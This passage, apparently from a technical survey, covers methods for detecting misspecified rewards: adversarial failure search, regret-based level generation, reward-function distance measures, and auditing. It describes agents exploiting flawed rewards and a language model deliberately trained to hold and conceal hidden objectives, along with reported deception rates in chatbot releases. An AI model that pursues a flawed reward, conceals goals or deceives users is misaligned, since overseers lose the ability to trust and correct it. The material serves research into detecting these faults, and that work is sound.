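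The search took 33 episodes to find a failure in the median humanoid agent. In a driving simulator, where hitting a wall counted as failure, it took 5 episodes, compared with about 1,000 for random testing. The median savings were 3,100-fold for the humanoid and 198-fold for driving. On the humanoid, the expected search time fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Replaying the starts that had caused failures in training was less reliable. It found no failures in one of the five humanoid agents, which had learned to handle those starts without becoming safe elsewhere.

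A failure that someone has hunted down gives no indication of how common such failures are. To estimate that, Uesato and colleagues draw risky starts more often than they would normally occur and then correct for having done so. If p(x) is the normal probability of start x, q(x) the altered one, and c is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate over n episodes is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\,c_t,\qquad q(x)\propto p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$$

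If the tester draws a start ten times as often as random testing would, that start counts a tenth as much. The estimate is correct on average even if the predictor is poor, as long as the predictor never rules out a start from which the agent can fail. The method needed 15,000 humanoid episodes to estimate the true failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, while random testing needed 510,000.

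The method has two weaknesses for detecting a wrong reward. First, somebody has to define failure beforehand, here as a collision or as the humanoid's head dropping below a certain height. Second, the method assumes that weaker agents fail in much the same way as the final one, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that it is insufficient when they don't. Weaker agents may not exploit a flawed reward that the final agent would. In the highway simulation by Pan and colleagues, the smaller networks did not park cars, so a predictor trained on them would have had no examples of that failure.

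### Searching for regret

A search for regret looks for levels in which the agent earns much less than the best policy would, whatever the reason, so it doesn't require a list of failures. Abdel Sadek and colleagues build such a search into training. An adversary, a program that selects levels, looks for those in which the current policy has high regret, and the agent trains on them. They aim to prevent goal misgeneralization, but the adversary's search is also a test that runs throughout training.

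Their first theorem shows why ordinary training is not enough. Such training maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels, and in practice it stops a little short of the maximum. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training may end with any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. As before, C-distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and β of deployment. If α ≤ ε, training may end with a policy that is optimal under the proxy goal but falls short of the best intended return in deployment by more than βC.

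The proof constructs such a policy, one that pursues the proxy everywhere. It loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. With α = 0.01, β = 1 and C = 0.9, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.9 after release. The theorem shows only that this policy is possible. Whether training produces it depends on which behaviours the network learns most easily.

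The second theorem concerns policies that come within ε of the smallest achievable worst-case regret:

$$\max_{\theta}G^{R}(\pi;\theta)\;\le\;\min_{\pi'}\max_{\theta}G^{R}(\pi';\theta)+\varepsilon$$

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any such policy is within ε of the best intended return in deployment, however rare the distinguishing levels were in training. They assume the agent can observe which level it is in, so one policy can in principle be optimal in all of them. The minimum on the right is then zero, so the policy's regret is at most ε in every level and therefore in every mix of levels. The guarantee weakens if the agent sees only part of the level, or if the adversary fails to find the worst levels.

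Real adversaries fail at this, so the researchers tested several in three grid worlds, each a 13-by-13 maze. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Ordinary training drew levels at random from this mix. The last column gives the approximate share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed before the agent reliably pursued the intended goal.

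| World | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese elsewhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | Many keys, few chests | 10% |

In CoinRun, 2% had been enough, so a share that is safe in one environment may be far too small in another. The share needed can also depend on how the agent's view encodes objects. In the dish maze, the view encoded the dish six times and the cheese only once. When the researchers encoded the dish once, ordinary training held up fairly well even with few distinguishing levels. Longer training helped a little. At a share of 0.1% in this maze, agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing after the usual 200 million steps. At lower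 shares, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match what most of the search methods achieved in 200 million.

The simpler of the two search methods kept a store of 4,096 levels with the highest estimated regret and returned to them in training. The other, called ACCEL, also made small random edits to stored levels and kept those with high regret. In the corner maze, both methods taught the intended goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing. When a separate algorithm calculated the exact best score for each level, ACCEL taught the intended goal in all three worlds at every share of distinguishing levels above zero.

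That calculation can seldom be done outside small mazes. A more practical estimate of regret takes the highest return the agent has achieved in a level and subtracts its current average. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the keys and chests environment. Chests are scarce in that environment's distinguishing levels, so the agent rarely scored well in them by chance. The estimate of the best possible score was therefore too low, which made the agent's shortfall look small. A tester who measures an agent against its own record tends to overlook the levels in which it has never done well.

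Even the more successful searches did not prevent every failure. When the researchers moved the cheese to each free square of a single maze, some agents that found it in most positions still failed in a few. When distinguishing levels became rare enough, the weaker search methods no longer found enough of them to change what the agent learned.

A search for the lowest score finds levels that nobody can solve. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried it in the corner maze, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 80% of the stored levels for most training mixes, compared with about 18% of randomly drawn levels with the cheese in the corner. The agents did not learn to solve ordinary levels either. A search for regret avoids unsolvable levels because the best possible score in them is also zero, so the regret is zero.

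### When the reward itself is in doubt

Computing regret requires a reward function, and when the reward is misspecified, the tester doesn't have the correct one. In the corridor, the robot that walks right from cell 9 has zero regret under the proxy reward but a regret of 1 under the intended reward. An adversary that computes regret from the proxy would therefore discard cell 9 as a level the robot has already mastered.

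Such a search can still help distinguish a faulty agent from a faulty reward, since only a faulty agent can cause high proxy regret. But it cannot identify which behaviour is bad.

In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) get the missing information from the designer, using a search to decide what to ask. They observe that engineers usually keep revising a reward as they find situations in which it causes bad behaviour, sometimes after the product is already in use. Their method, Assisted Reward Design, tries to find those situations during development.

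The designer starts by writing a reward that works in a few environments. It is a weighted sum of features, such as speed and distance from other cars, so writing it means choosing a set of weights w̃. The program does not treat these as the intended weights w\*. It takes them only as evidence about w\*, on the assumption that the designer chose them because they produce good behaviour in the environments she looked at. The assumption comes from *Inverse Reward Design*, and in symbols it reads

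$$P(\tilde w\mid w^{*},\mathcal M)\;\propto\;\exp\Big[\kappa\sum_{M\in\mathcal M}R_{w^{*}}\big(\xi_{\tilde w,M}\big)\Big]$$

Here 𝓜 is the set of environments she considered, and ξ is the behaviour that earns the most under w̃ in environment M. The better this behaviour is by the intended standard, the more likely she is to write w̃. The number κ measures how careful she is. Applying Bayes' rule to the formula gives a probability for each possible set of intended weights w\*.

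The program then looks for the environment about which the designer's answer should reduce its uncertainty most. It measures uncertainty by the entropy H, which is 1 bit when two possibilities are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The expected information gain from environment M is

$$f(M)=H\big[w\mid\text{answers so far}\big]-\mathbb E\Big[H\big[w\mid\text{answers so far and the answer for }M\big]\Big]$$

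The program proposes the environment with the highest f(M). The designer watches the behavior that the current reward produces there and writes a revised reward, either for the new environment alone or for all the environments so far. The program uses the revised reward to update its belief, then searches for the next environment.

The corridor is small enough to work this out by hand. Suppose the program considers two candidates for the intended reward, "parcel" and "cell 10", starting at even odds. Assume the designer is very careful and a robot rewarded only for the parcel stops once it picks the parcel up. After looking at starts 0 to 5, she writes the reward for cell 10. She was certain to write this if she wanted the robot in cell 10, but the chance was one half if she wanted the parcel, because either reward would have satisfied her. The probability of "parcel" therefore falls from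 1/2 to 1/3, which leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty. Asking her about a start in cell 3 would remove 0.32 bits on average, because a designer who wants the parcel could again write either reward. Asking about a start in cell 9 would remove all 0.92 bits, because she would reject the wrong reward there.

In a realistic problem, the program can only approximate this calculation. He and Dragan represent the belief by 500 sampled sets of weights and compare 64 randomly drawn environments in each round, which took about four minutes on a rented computer. The program plans only one question ahead. To save computation, it also treats the designer's next answer as exactly the intended weights.

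### Informative environments and hard-looking ones

He and Dragan tried the method on a simulated car that has to merge into the left lane of a three-lane highway. Varying the positions of two other cars and two traffic cones gives about 274,000 development environments. The reward has six weighted features. The deployment environments came from a similar set, but with the other cars placed closer to the merging car.

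In the first study, a program simulated the designer. The researchers fixed the intended weights so they could measure regret. They compared the informative environments with random ones and with those that looked hardest, where cars and cones were closest to the car under test. Over nine rounds, the informative environments led to rewards with lower regret in deployment than either alternative. They also exposed more of the current reward's faults, since its regret relative to the average deployment environment was higher in them than in the environments proposed by the other two methods.

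The hard-looking environments probably did less well because a crowded road is an obvious place to look for trouble. He and Dragan suggest that earlier revisions of the reward had already dealt with close encounters, so further crowded scenes rarely made the car fail. Those scenes also resembled one another. In one of the informative environments, the road was nearly empty, and the car crashed. The program had searched for scenes in which the rewards that were still plausible would have different consequences, rather than for crashes, and the current reward often turned out to be wrong in those scenes.

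In the second study, 14 robotics experts from the researchers' own institution designed rewards for the car over four rounds with each method. No intended reward was available this time, so He and Dragan counted violations of seven rules, including speeding, collisions, leaving the road and harsh steering or acceleration. The rewards experts wrote using informative environments led to the fewest violations in deployment. The experts watched the car in the proposed environments and judged its behaviour worse in the informative ones than in the hard-looking ones.

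If rule violations are a good enough measure for a study, a program could search for them directly and save the designer's time. He and Dragan report that this is common in industry, but they object that rules miss subtle failures. In the environments that experts rated worst, the car broke none of the seven rules, though in several it narrowly avoided a collision. Tailgating breaks no rule either, while slamming on the brakes breaks the comfort rule even when an accident ahead justifies it. A list of rules has the same weakness as a designer's list of suspicions, and the objection also applies to the failure definitions of Uesato and colleagues. It limits the expert study too, because the advantage in rule violations concerns the coarser faults. The evidence on subtler faults consists of ratings by 14 colleagues.

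### Showing the answer instead of writing it

Some people find it easier to show what they want than to put it into numbers. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let a program choose environments in which an expert demonstrates the task, and infer the reward from the demonstrations. Their program also keeps a belief about the intended reward, but it chooses environments by regret. For an environment T, it considers the policy that would serve best as a compromise between all the rewards it finds plausible, and calculates how far this policy is likely to fall short. It then selects the environment in which the shortfall is greatest:

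$$\max_{T}\,\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb E_{R\sim\text{belief}}\Big[\max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';T)-V^{R}(\pi;T)\Big]$$

This lets a program search for regret without knowing the intended reward. It also avoids questions whose answers would make no difference. In the corridor, starting in cell 3 has an expected shortfall of zero because walking right is best under both candidate rewards, even though asking about it would have yielded 0.32 bits of information. With the same belief as before, the shortfall in cell 9 is 1/3, the probability that the designer wants the parcel. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if the greatest shortfall reaches zero, the average of the plausible rewards produces optimal behaviour in every environment in the set.

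A maze with three goal squares and several strips of lava illustrates the method. The program can move obstacles, but not the goals or the lava, and it receives two expert demonstrations in each maze it selects. After three mazes, it had located all three goals and most of the lava. When the expert always demonstrated in the same maze, the program learned only about the nearest goal, and more demonstrations there would not have helped. Randomly generated mazes did not reveal all the goals either, and some were unsolvable, so the expert's effort on those was wasted.

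The results on harder control tasks are less clear. The researchers trained new policies on the learned rewards and tested them in environments in which they had never seen the expert. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert 100, these were the average scores for three ways of choosing where the expert demonstrates:

| Task | Chosen by regret | Chosen at random | One environment only |
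|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Choosing environments by regret beat choosing them at random on two tasks and did slightly worse on the other two, but none of these differences exceeds about one and a half times its standard error. It beat using a single environment more consistently. Outside the maze, most of that advantage may come from having several environments, regardless of the selection method.

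Asking a person is therefore a workable answer to the objection that the intended reward is missing, but it relies on assumptions about the person and the form of the reward. Both methods model her as nearly optimal, but the search shows her unusual cases, where she may find it hardest to know what she wants. He and Dragan also assume that some choice of feature weights gives the right behaviour everywhere. If none of the features represents lava, no weights will keep a robot out of it. A designer who notices this can add a feature, and the program then recalculates its belief from all her earlier answers. The search can help her notice by showing her a map that exposes the missing feature, but only if the maps it searches include lava.

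### The limits of the search space

A search can find revealing conditions only among the environments it is given. Uesato and colleagues deliberately limited their search to the distribution on which the agent had trained. He and Dragan write that their method works best when the development environments include everything that can occur in deployment, and that otherwise the robot may fail in unforeseen ways after release. In their simulation, the other cars always drive at constant speed, so none of the 274,000 environments could have revealed how the reward handles a driver who suddenly brakes.

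The second theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues has the same condition. It covers every mix of levels within the specified space and nothing outside it. Their experiments show that this limit matters. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could move the walls and the mouse but not the cheese. When the training mix contained no distinguishing levels, the search had none to copy, and the agents learned the wrong goal. In a further experiment, the edits could put the cheese on any free square, and ACCEL found distinguishing levels even though the original mix had none.

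Allowing the cheese to move requires much less foresight than suspecting that the agent will run to the corner. A designer can include many such variations without a reason for any of them. It is harder for her to vary something she has never thought of as variable, such as the behaviour of the other drivers.

A very wide space creates a different problem, because the search can examine only a small part of it. If one environment in a thousand would reveal a fault, a round of Assisted Reward Design with 64 random candidates has about a 6% chance of including one, and nine rounds have about a 44% chance. The formula for information gain cannot select an environment that was not among the candidates. He and Dragan suggest constructing environments directly instead of sampling them. ACCEL does something similar when it edits the most promising levels it has found, but it still needs an estimate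 of regret to identify them.

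## Examining the reward function instead of the behaviour

All the tests described so far run an agent, and they expose a faulty reward only if the agent acts on the fault. A tester who has the reward function can check it directly, without running an agent. In the corridor example, she can enter the move from cell 9 to cell 10 with the parcel uncollected and see that it earns 1 point.

On the third view of testing, evaluators should routinely enter unfamiliar inputs into the reward function and check the scores. The main argument for this is that testing a policy shows only how the reward shaped behaviour in one training run.

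### Two ways a policy can mislead

Researchers usually check a learned reward by training a policy on it and watching what the policy does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020) points out that this test can reject a sound reward because the training algorithm failed to optimise it, or pass a bad one because it happens to produce the right behaviour in the test environment. Suppose an agent can go to A, B or C, and the user likes A best and C least. If the learned reward ranks A first but C above B, the agent still goes to A and passes the test. If A is closed after release, the agent goes to C instead of B.

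Their experiments include a case of the second error. The task was to steer a point around a wall to a goal. Returns were negative, so scores nearer zero are better, and a trained policy scored −5.2 under the true reward. Two versions of one learning method each produced a reward and a policy together, and the policies scored −5.4 and −5.1. But when the researchers trained new policies from scratch on the two learned rewards, the scores fell to −27.3 and −30.7. A tester who judged the rewards by the policies that came with them would have approved both.

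Running a policy also takes time and can be dangerous. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) note in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that trying out experimental policies is often prohibitive in driving or health care. A tester can examine the reward function before any policy exists.

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, also argue that objectives may be simpler than the means of achieving them. They borrow an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a strange city. The visitor cannot predict a single turn but can predict where the drive will end. They expect the gap to widen, because agents will become more capable while human objectives stay about as complex as they are. This is a reason to expect that *intended* rewards will remain easier to understand than policies. It is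 less clear that learned rewards will, since a reward model for a language model is itself a large neural network.

### A distorted reward that still worked

Michaud and colleagues tested the approach in a small grid world. The agent receives an image of 11 by 11 grey squares and earns 1 point for reaching a goal block, which appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner. They recorded an expert policy's moves and trained a network to reproduce the true reward for each move from the images before and after it. On moves like these, the learned reward closely matched the true one.

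To find out how the network did this, they calculated how strongly its output responded to each pixel. The true rule depends on both images, because the agent covers the goal when it arrives and only the earlier image shows where the goal was. The network responded almost entirely to the later image. The researchers therefore guessed that it had learned a different rule, which gives 0 if a goal block is visible and 1 if none is.

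They tested the guess on handmade images. When they removed the goal, the network gave nearly 1 point, although the agent had not reached it. When they put in two goals and let the agent reach one, the network gave nearly 0, because the other was still visible. With many goal blocks in the image, the score was well below zero.

At this point, a tester would probably reject the reward for any environment with two goals. Michaud and colleagues then trained policies in such an environment, and those trained on the learned reward earned almost the same true return as those trained on the true reward. The learned reward gave about 0 for being on a goal and slightly less than 0 elsewhere. Both values were wrong, but an agent responds only to differences in reward, and reaching a goal still scored higher than not reaching one.

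The result is a problem for the third view. Michaud and colleagues correctly identified the network's rule and predicted that its scores would change, but the change did no harm. They acknowledge that their methods treat all changes in output as equally important, even though multiplying every reward by a large positive number makes no difference to the agent, while swapping the scores of the best and second-best states may completely change what it does. They call the methods conservative, meaning that the methods detect major differences along with many irrelevant ones.

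They also describe an environment in which the learned reward would fail. If touching some object removed all the goal blocks, the network would score the empty grid as a success, and the agent would head for that object. Nobody ran this experiment, but the learned rule makes the outcome easy to predict. Watching the successful policies in the two-goal grid would have given no sign of this failure.

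A similar thing happened in the video game Seaquest. The learned reward responded most to the score display, which changes when the player earns a point. With the display removed, the learned reward became noisy, but a policy trained on it still earned a true return of 540, compared with 934 for a policy trained on the true reward. With the display present, the figures were 712 and 1,746. Removing the display therefore did not widen the gap between policies trained on the learned and true rewards.

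### Accurate rewards that produced bad policies

The opposite combination also occurs and is more dangerous. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward functions that did very well on test data, but policies trained on them performed very badly. The three simulated robot tasks were reaching for a target with an arm, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they recorded attempts of varying quality and used the true reward to label which of two attempts was better. A network learned from 52,326 such comparisons to give the better attempt a higher score.

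The table shows how often each learned reward picked the better of two new attempts, and how often policies succeeded after training on the learned or the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the bad policy a higher score than the good one, so poor training does not explain the failures. In the reaching task, the bad policy scored 45.0 and the good one 3.4.

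The true reward for reaching depends only on the distance from fingertip to target and the effort of the motors. The network also received "distractor" features, which were the angles and speeds of the two joints and the coordinates of the target. In the recorded attempts, high speed went with high reward slightly more often than not, so the network learned to reward speed a little. This hardly mattered for the recordings, but the trained arm folded itself up and spun much faster than in any of them, until the small bonus for speed outweighed the rest of the learned reward. When Tien and colleagues removed the distractors, the policy improved drastically, while accuracy on the test comparisons rose only slightly.

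Removing irrelevant features does not always help. In the feeding task, the main fault involved a relevant feature, the spoon's position relative to the mouth. In nearly all recorded attempts, the spoon approached the face from the front, so moving it further in that direction almost always brought it closer to the mouth. The network learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, and the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

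Missing information had a similar effect. When the network could not observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the contents, and it succeeded 4% of the time instead of 97%. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, also without observing the food. Accuracy was a poor guide to such problems. When the labels contained errors, some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons led to worse policies than others with 98.5%. One exception was a running robot whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. With the larger sets of comparisons, its learned reward roughly agreed with the true one.

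*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2024) proves that a sufficiently low average error on the data guarantees low regret, but how low it must be depends on the data. For any fixed error, however small, there are realistic data distributions for which a reward with that error can still produce a policy with high regret. As an invented example, suppose a learned reward is right except in one situation in 10,000, to which it gives far too many points. Its average error on the data can be tiny, but a policy that learns to bring about that situation at every step will receive the wrong reward every time.

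These results support the third view in one respect, because a reward can look excellent until someone tests it on unfamiliar inputs. But Tien and colleagues found the inputs that exposed the problem by training policies. They could then explain the spinning arm by the network's response to speed. A tester who had only the network would have found slight responses to many features, and would have had to decide that the one to speed was worth pursuing.

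She would also have to repeat the examination for every new reward model. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) describes six small grid worlds built with deliberate coincidences in the training data. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and is calm when it stays still. If the recorded agents walk straight to the goal and stop there, calm water predicts success, and the learned reward may be high for standing still anywhere. In one of these worlds, where the agent also had to avoid lava, policies from standard training had an average return of 8.7 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 12.8. Chen and colleagues attribute most such variation to how often the learned reward depended on the wrong feature. Approving one reward model is therefore little evidence that the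 next one is sound, even if the developer trains it in the same way.

### Comparing two rewards without a policy

Michaud and colleagues lacked a way to tell harmful differences between rewards from harmless ones. Gleave and colleagues had proposed a measure that ignores some harmless differences, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It takes two reward functions and returns a distance between 0 and 1 without training a policy.

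Three changes to a reward never alter which policy is best in an endless task with discounting. A designer can multiply all rewards by the same positive number, or add the same number to each. She can also add "shaping", such as a bonus for each step towards the parcel and a matching deduction for each step back. To do this, she picks any function Φ of the state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a move from s to s′, where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. Over a whole episode, these additions cancel except for a term that depends on the start. EPIC is a pseudometric. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that a pseudometric can assign distance zero to two functions with different numerical values. A tester needs this if the functions always favour the same policies.

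The first step of EPIC removes the shaping. It replaces the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′ with

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb E\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn independently at random. If shaping raises the reward for arriving in s′, it lowers the rewards for leaving s′ by a corresponding amount, so adding the average reward for leaving cancels the effect. The other two terms do the same for s and remove any constant.

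The second step takes a sample of moves, called the coverage distribution, and calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over that sample. The distance is

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

In the example of the user with three places to go, suppose the intended rewards for arriving at A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and the learned rewards are 2, 0 and 1. Because the reward depends only on where the agent arrives, EPIC's first step only subtracts a constant from each reward function. If the sample contains the three arrivals equally often, the correlation and the distance are both 0.5. EPIC therefore detects the fault, even though the agent behaves perfectly as long as it can reach A. But if the sample never includes an arrival at C, the two rewards are perfectly correlated and the distance is 0.

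Gleave and colleagues demonstrated the danger with a reward they call Mirage. It equals the true reward in the maze except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Measured on random moves, Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.017, less than the 0.036 for a learned reward that produced good policies. But policies trained on Mirage scored −30.4. When the sample mixed random moves with an expert's, the agent got round the wall and then strayed from the goal, and the distance rose to 0.397. The researchers conclude that any method that tests a reward only by its outputs, including training a policy, can assess it only on the moves that occur in the test.

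The same condition appears in their main theorem, which bounds the regret, under reward R_A, of using the best policy for R_B:

$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D(R_A,R_B)$$

The norm ‖R_A‖₂ measures the overall size of the rewards. K measures how poorly the sample covers the moves that the two best policies make. If one of them makes some move a hundred times as often as the sample contains it, K is at least 100. The corridor has 22 states (eleven positions, with the parcel collected or not) and three actions, so even a sample that covers every combination of state, action and next state equally may need a K of 22 × 22 × 3 = 1,452. The bound is then useful only if the distance is very small. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance built like EPIC can bound regret as a share of the gap between the best and worst returns achievable in the environment.

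EPIC is also hard to apply in practice because it needs a second reward to compare with, and the natural choice is the intended one, which nobody has outside benchmarks. Michaud and colleagues, two of whom also worked on EPIC, concede that EPIC on its own therefore gives little insight into the accuracy of rewards in real use. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods or from different data, and trusting a large cluster of similar ones more than an outlier. That could identify a reward model that went wrong when the others didn't, but it would not help if all the training data showed spoons approaching the mouth from the front.

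### Impossible moves and unfamiliar ones

EPIC draws S and S′ independently, so it evaluates the reward function on moves that cannot happen, such as going from cell 0 to cell 8 of the corridor in a single step. Gleave and colleagues intended this because the rules of the environment may change between training and use, and a move that is impossible in one may be possible in the other.

"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" illustrates the benefit of comparing rewards directly with two rewards for a three-by-three grid, one of which heavily penalises falling off a cliff. If the agent always moves where it intends to, the same route is best under both rewards, so a test of behaviour would find no difference. If the floor is slippery, the reward with the cliff penalty favours a detour. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, and computing it doesn't require simulating a slippery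 floor.

EPIC works well for a reward written as an explicit formula, since the formula has a definite meaning for every pair of states. A learned reward is trained only on moves that occurred. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. The network will output a reward for this move, but the value is probably arbitrary, and EPIC will include it in the distance it calculates between reward functions.

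One experiment tested how much impossible moves distort EPIC, a measure of the distance between reward functions. It used a reward that was equivalent to the true one for every possible move and random for every impossible move. In a task where an agent avoids bouncing balls, the EPIC distance between this reward and the true one was 0.64. Yet a policy trained on it did at least as well as one trained on the true reward, because the agent never received the random rewards.

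Their own measure, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), changes only the first step. It draws the random states from a model T of how the environment behaves, which may itself be learned:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb E\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

S′ is now a state that can follow s, and S″ is one that can follow s′. In the last term, S″ may not be able to follow S′, but the two are at least close together. In the corridor, DARD would compare a step from cell 4 to cell 5 with other nearby steps and would never evaluate the reward for a leap to cell 8. The DARD distance was zero for the reward that was random only on impossible moves.

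The clearest comparison comes from a robot arm with two learned rewards, one from numerical scores and one from pairwise comparisons. Policies trained on them earned 82.3 and 32.8, so the first reward was much better. On randomly generated moves, EPIC put the better reward further from the true reward, at 0.182 against 0.165. DARD ranked them correctly, at 0.050 against 0.064, but these distances don't show how different the policies were. DARD also mostly measures noise if neighbouring moves all earn nearly the same, and an inaccurate model of the environment can make different rewards look alike.

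DARD also loses the advantage EPIC had on the slippery floor. It assumes that the environment will work in much the same way after release, and if that is wrong, it may never score the moves that matter. The tester has to choose how wide a range of inputs to score. A wide range reveals more faults, but many of the bad scores will be for situations that never arise, while a narrow range avoids most of these false alarms but can miss the fault that causes a failure.

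Gleave and colleagues advise covering plausible moves broadly, but the tester must decide which moves are plausible, and she can't do that from the network's output. *GIFT* describes a robot that has learned to pack a bag from demonstrations with a paintbrush and may give arbitrary scores to modelling clay. Its score for clay may be no more reliable than its score for teleporting, but a robot that packs for art classes will eventually encounter clay. The tester can distinguish the two cases only if she knows how people will use the robot.

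Even when a comparison uses only possible moves, the choice of moves can change which learned reward appears closer to the true one. Tien and colleagues measured the EPIC distance of two learned rewards from the true reward. The larger network's reward was closer on the kind of data used for reward learning (0.210 against 0.233), but further away on the states that arose while policies trained on these rewards (0.707 against 0.598). Since training data rarely determine a single reward function, both networks could fit the data well and still differ on the states the policies reached.

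### Searching a language model for planted beliefs

Nobody can list all the plausible inputs to a language model, and an outside auditor usually has no access to the reward used to train it. Researchers have measured particular biases in reward models, such as a preference for longer responses, but only biases they already suspected. An alternative is to examine the trained language model for signs of what its training rewarded.

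Samuel Marks and colleagues tested this in 2025 (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*). They trained a model to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models score highly. One was that recipes score better with chocolate, even when chocolate is completely inappropriate, and another was that a country's name should come with its population in brackets. They then trained the model to conceal these beliefs, and teams of researchers tried to find out what was wrong with it. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) reports that not every team succeeded, even after tens of hours of work.

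An auditor who only chats with such a model has the same problem as the designer, because she has to choose which topics to test. She would have no reason to ask for recipes, and even if she did, she might ask for a hundred before she noticed the chocolate. Kocher and colleagues' method compares the model with its base model, the version from before the special training, while both process ordinary web text, so the auditor doesn't have to choose a topic.

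At each point in a text, a language model gives every word or word fragment in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well it would fit next. For a fragment v after the text x, Diff Mining computes

$$\Delta^{v}(x)=\ell^{v}_{\text{trained}}(x)-\ell^{v}_{\text{base}}(x)$$

The method notes the fragments whose scores have risen most, then counts how often each one appears among them. With the recommended settings, it uses the first 30 positions in each of 1,000 texts and keeps the top 100 fragments at each position. A fragment that rises repeatedly in unrelated texts is probably a trace of the special training. The auditor needs these scores from both models, but does not need access to their internal workings. The method can work even if the model never writes about chocolate, because a small rise in the word's score is enough, even if the word remains far too unlikely to appear in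 an answer.

Kocher and colleagues applied the method to an openly available replication of the audited model, built on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The four highest-ranked fragments were all versions of "AI", which fits the common theme of the beliefs. "Kotlin", a programming language that features in one of the beliefs, ranked fifth, and "chocolate" ranked eighth. The names of chemical elements, several other programming languages and "population" ranked lower. A single pass over the text produced words related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs, without any test designed to find those beliefs.

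The auditor still has to work out what the words mean. One planted belief is that reward models penalise a certain data type in Kotlin code, and an auditor who sees only the word "Kotlin" learns neither the penalty nor the data type. Kocher and colleagues also had the full list of beliefs when they matched the words to them. Someone without that list would have topics to investigate, which is much better than starting with nothing but is not yet a finding. Kocher and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation is limited and that the method needs to be tested in more auditing games.

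The choice of text matters here too. One planted belief was that reward models favour colour words in Spanish answers, and colour words emerged only when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text. School mathematics problems brought up a belief about writing probabilities as odds. The method may also depend on the planted beliefs being about things that have their own names. If training had taught the model only that longer answers score better, it is hard to say which word would have emerged.

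## Testing on conditions that resemble deployment

An auditor who finds "chocolate" near the top of such a list knows that training has changed how the model treats chocolate, but not how many users will get it in a recipe that should have none. Similarly, a test that starts the robot in cell 9 of the corridor doesn't show how often users will start it there.

On the fourth view, evaluators should test a system on a sample of the conditions it will meet in use. A constructed test can show that a fault is possible, but a developer deciding whether to release a model, and which of twenty faults to repair first, also needs to know how often each one will occur. She can estimate this from a sample of real use. The sample doesn't depend on anyone's suspicions or on the limits of a search space, because its variety comes from users.

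Constructed tests can even make a model look more deceptive than its predecessor when it is less deceptive with real users. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied GPT-5.2, describes a test in which the company removed the images from questions about charts and checked whether the model answered anyway. GPT-5.2 Thinking, the version that reasons at length before it replies, invented answers more readily than its predecessors, partly because some questions required the answer to be just a number. In a trial with real users before the release, it was deceptive 1.6% of the time, significantly less often than GPT-5.1.

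OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers an August update to ChatGPT, reports a similar gap. In long conversations about self-harm with simulated users who tried to draw out unsafe replies, 9.9% of the updated model's replies broke OpenAI's policy, compared with 3.3% for the previous model. Experiments with real users showed no increase. OpenAI had not yet explained the disparity. The simulated users may have found a real fault, since a live experiment can miss a rise in something rare. But the test could not show how common the fault was, and OpenAI warns against using its error rates to estimate that.

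### Replaying old conversations with a new model

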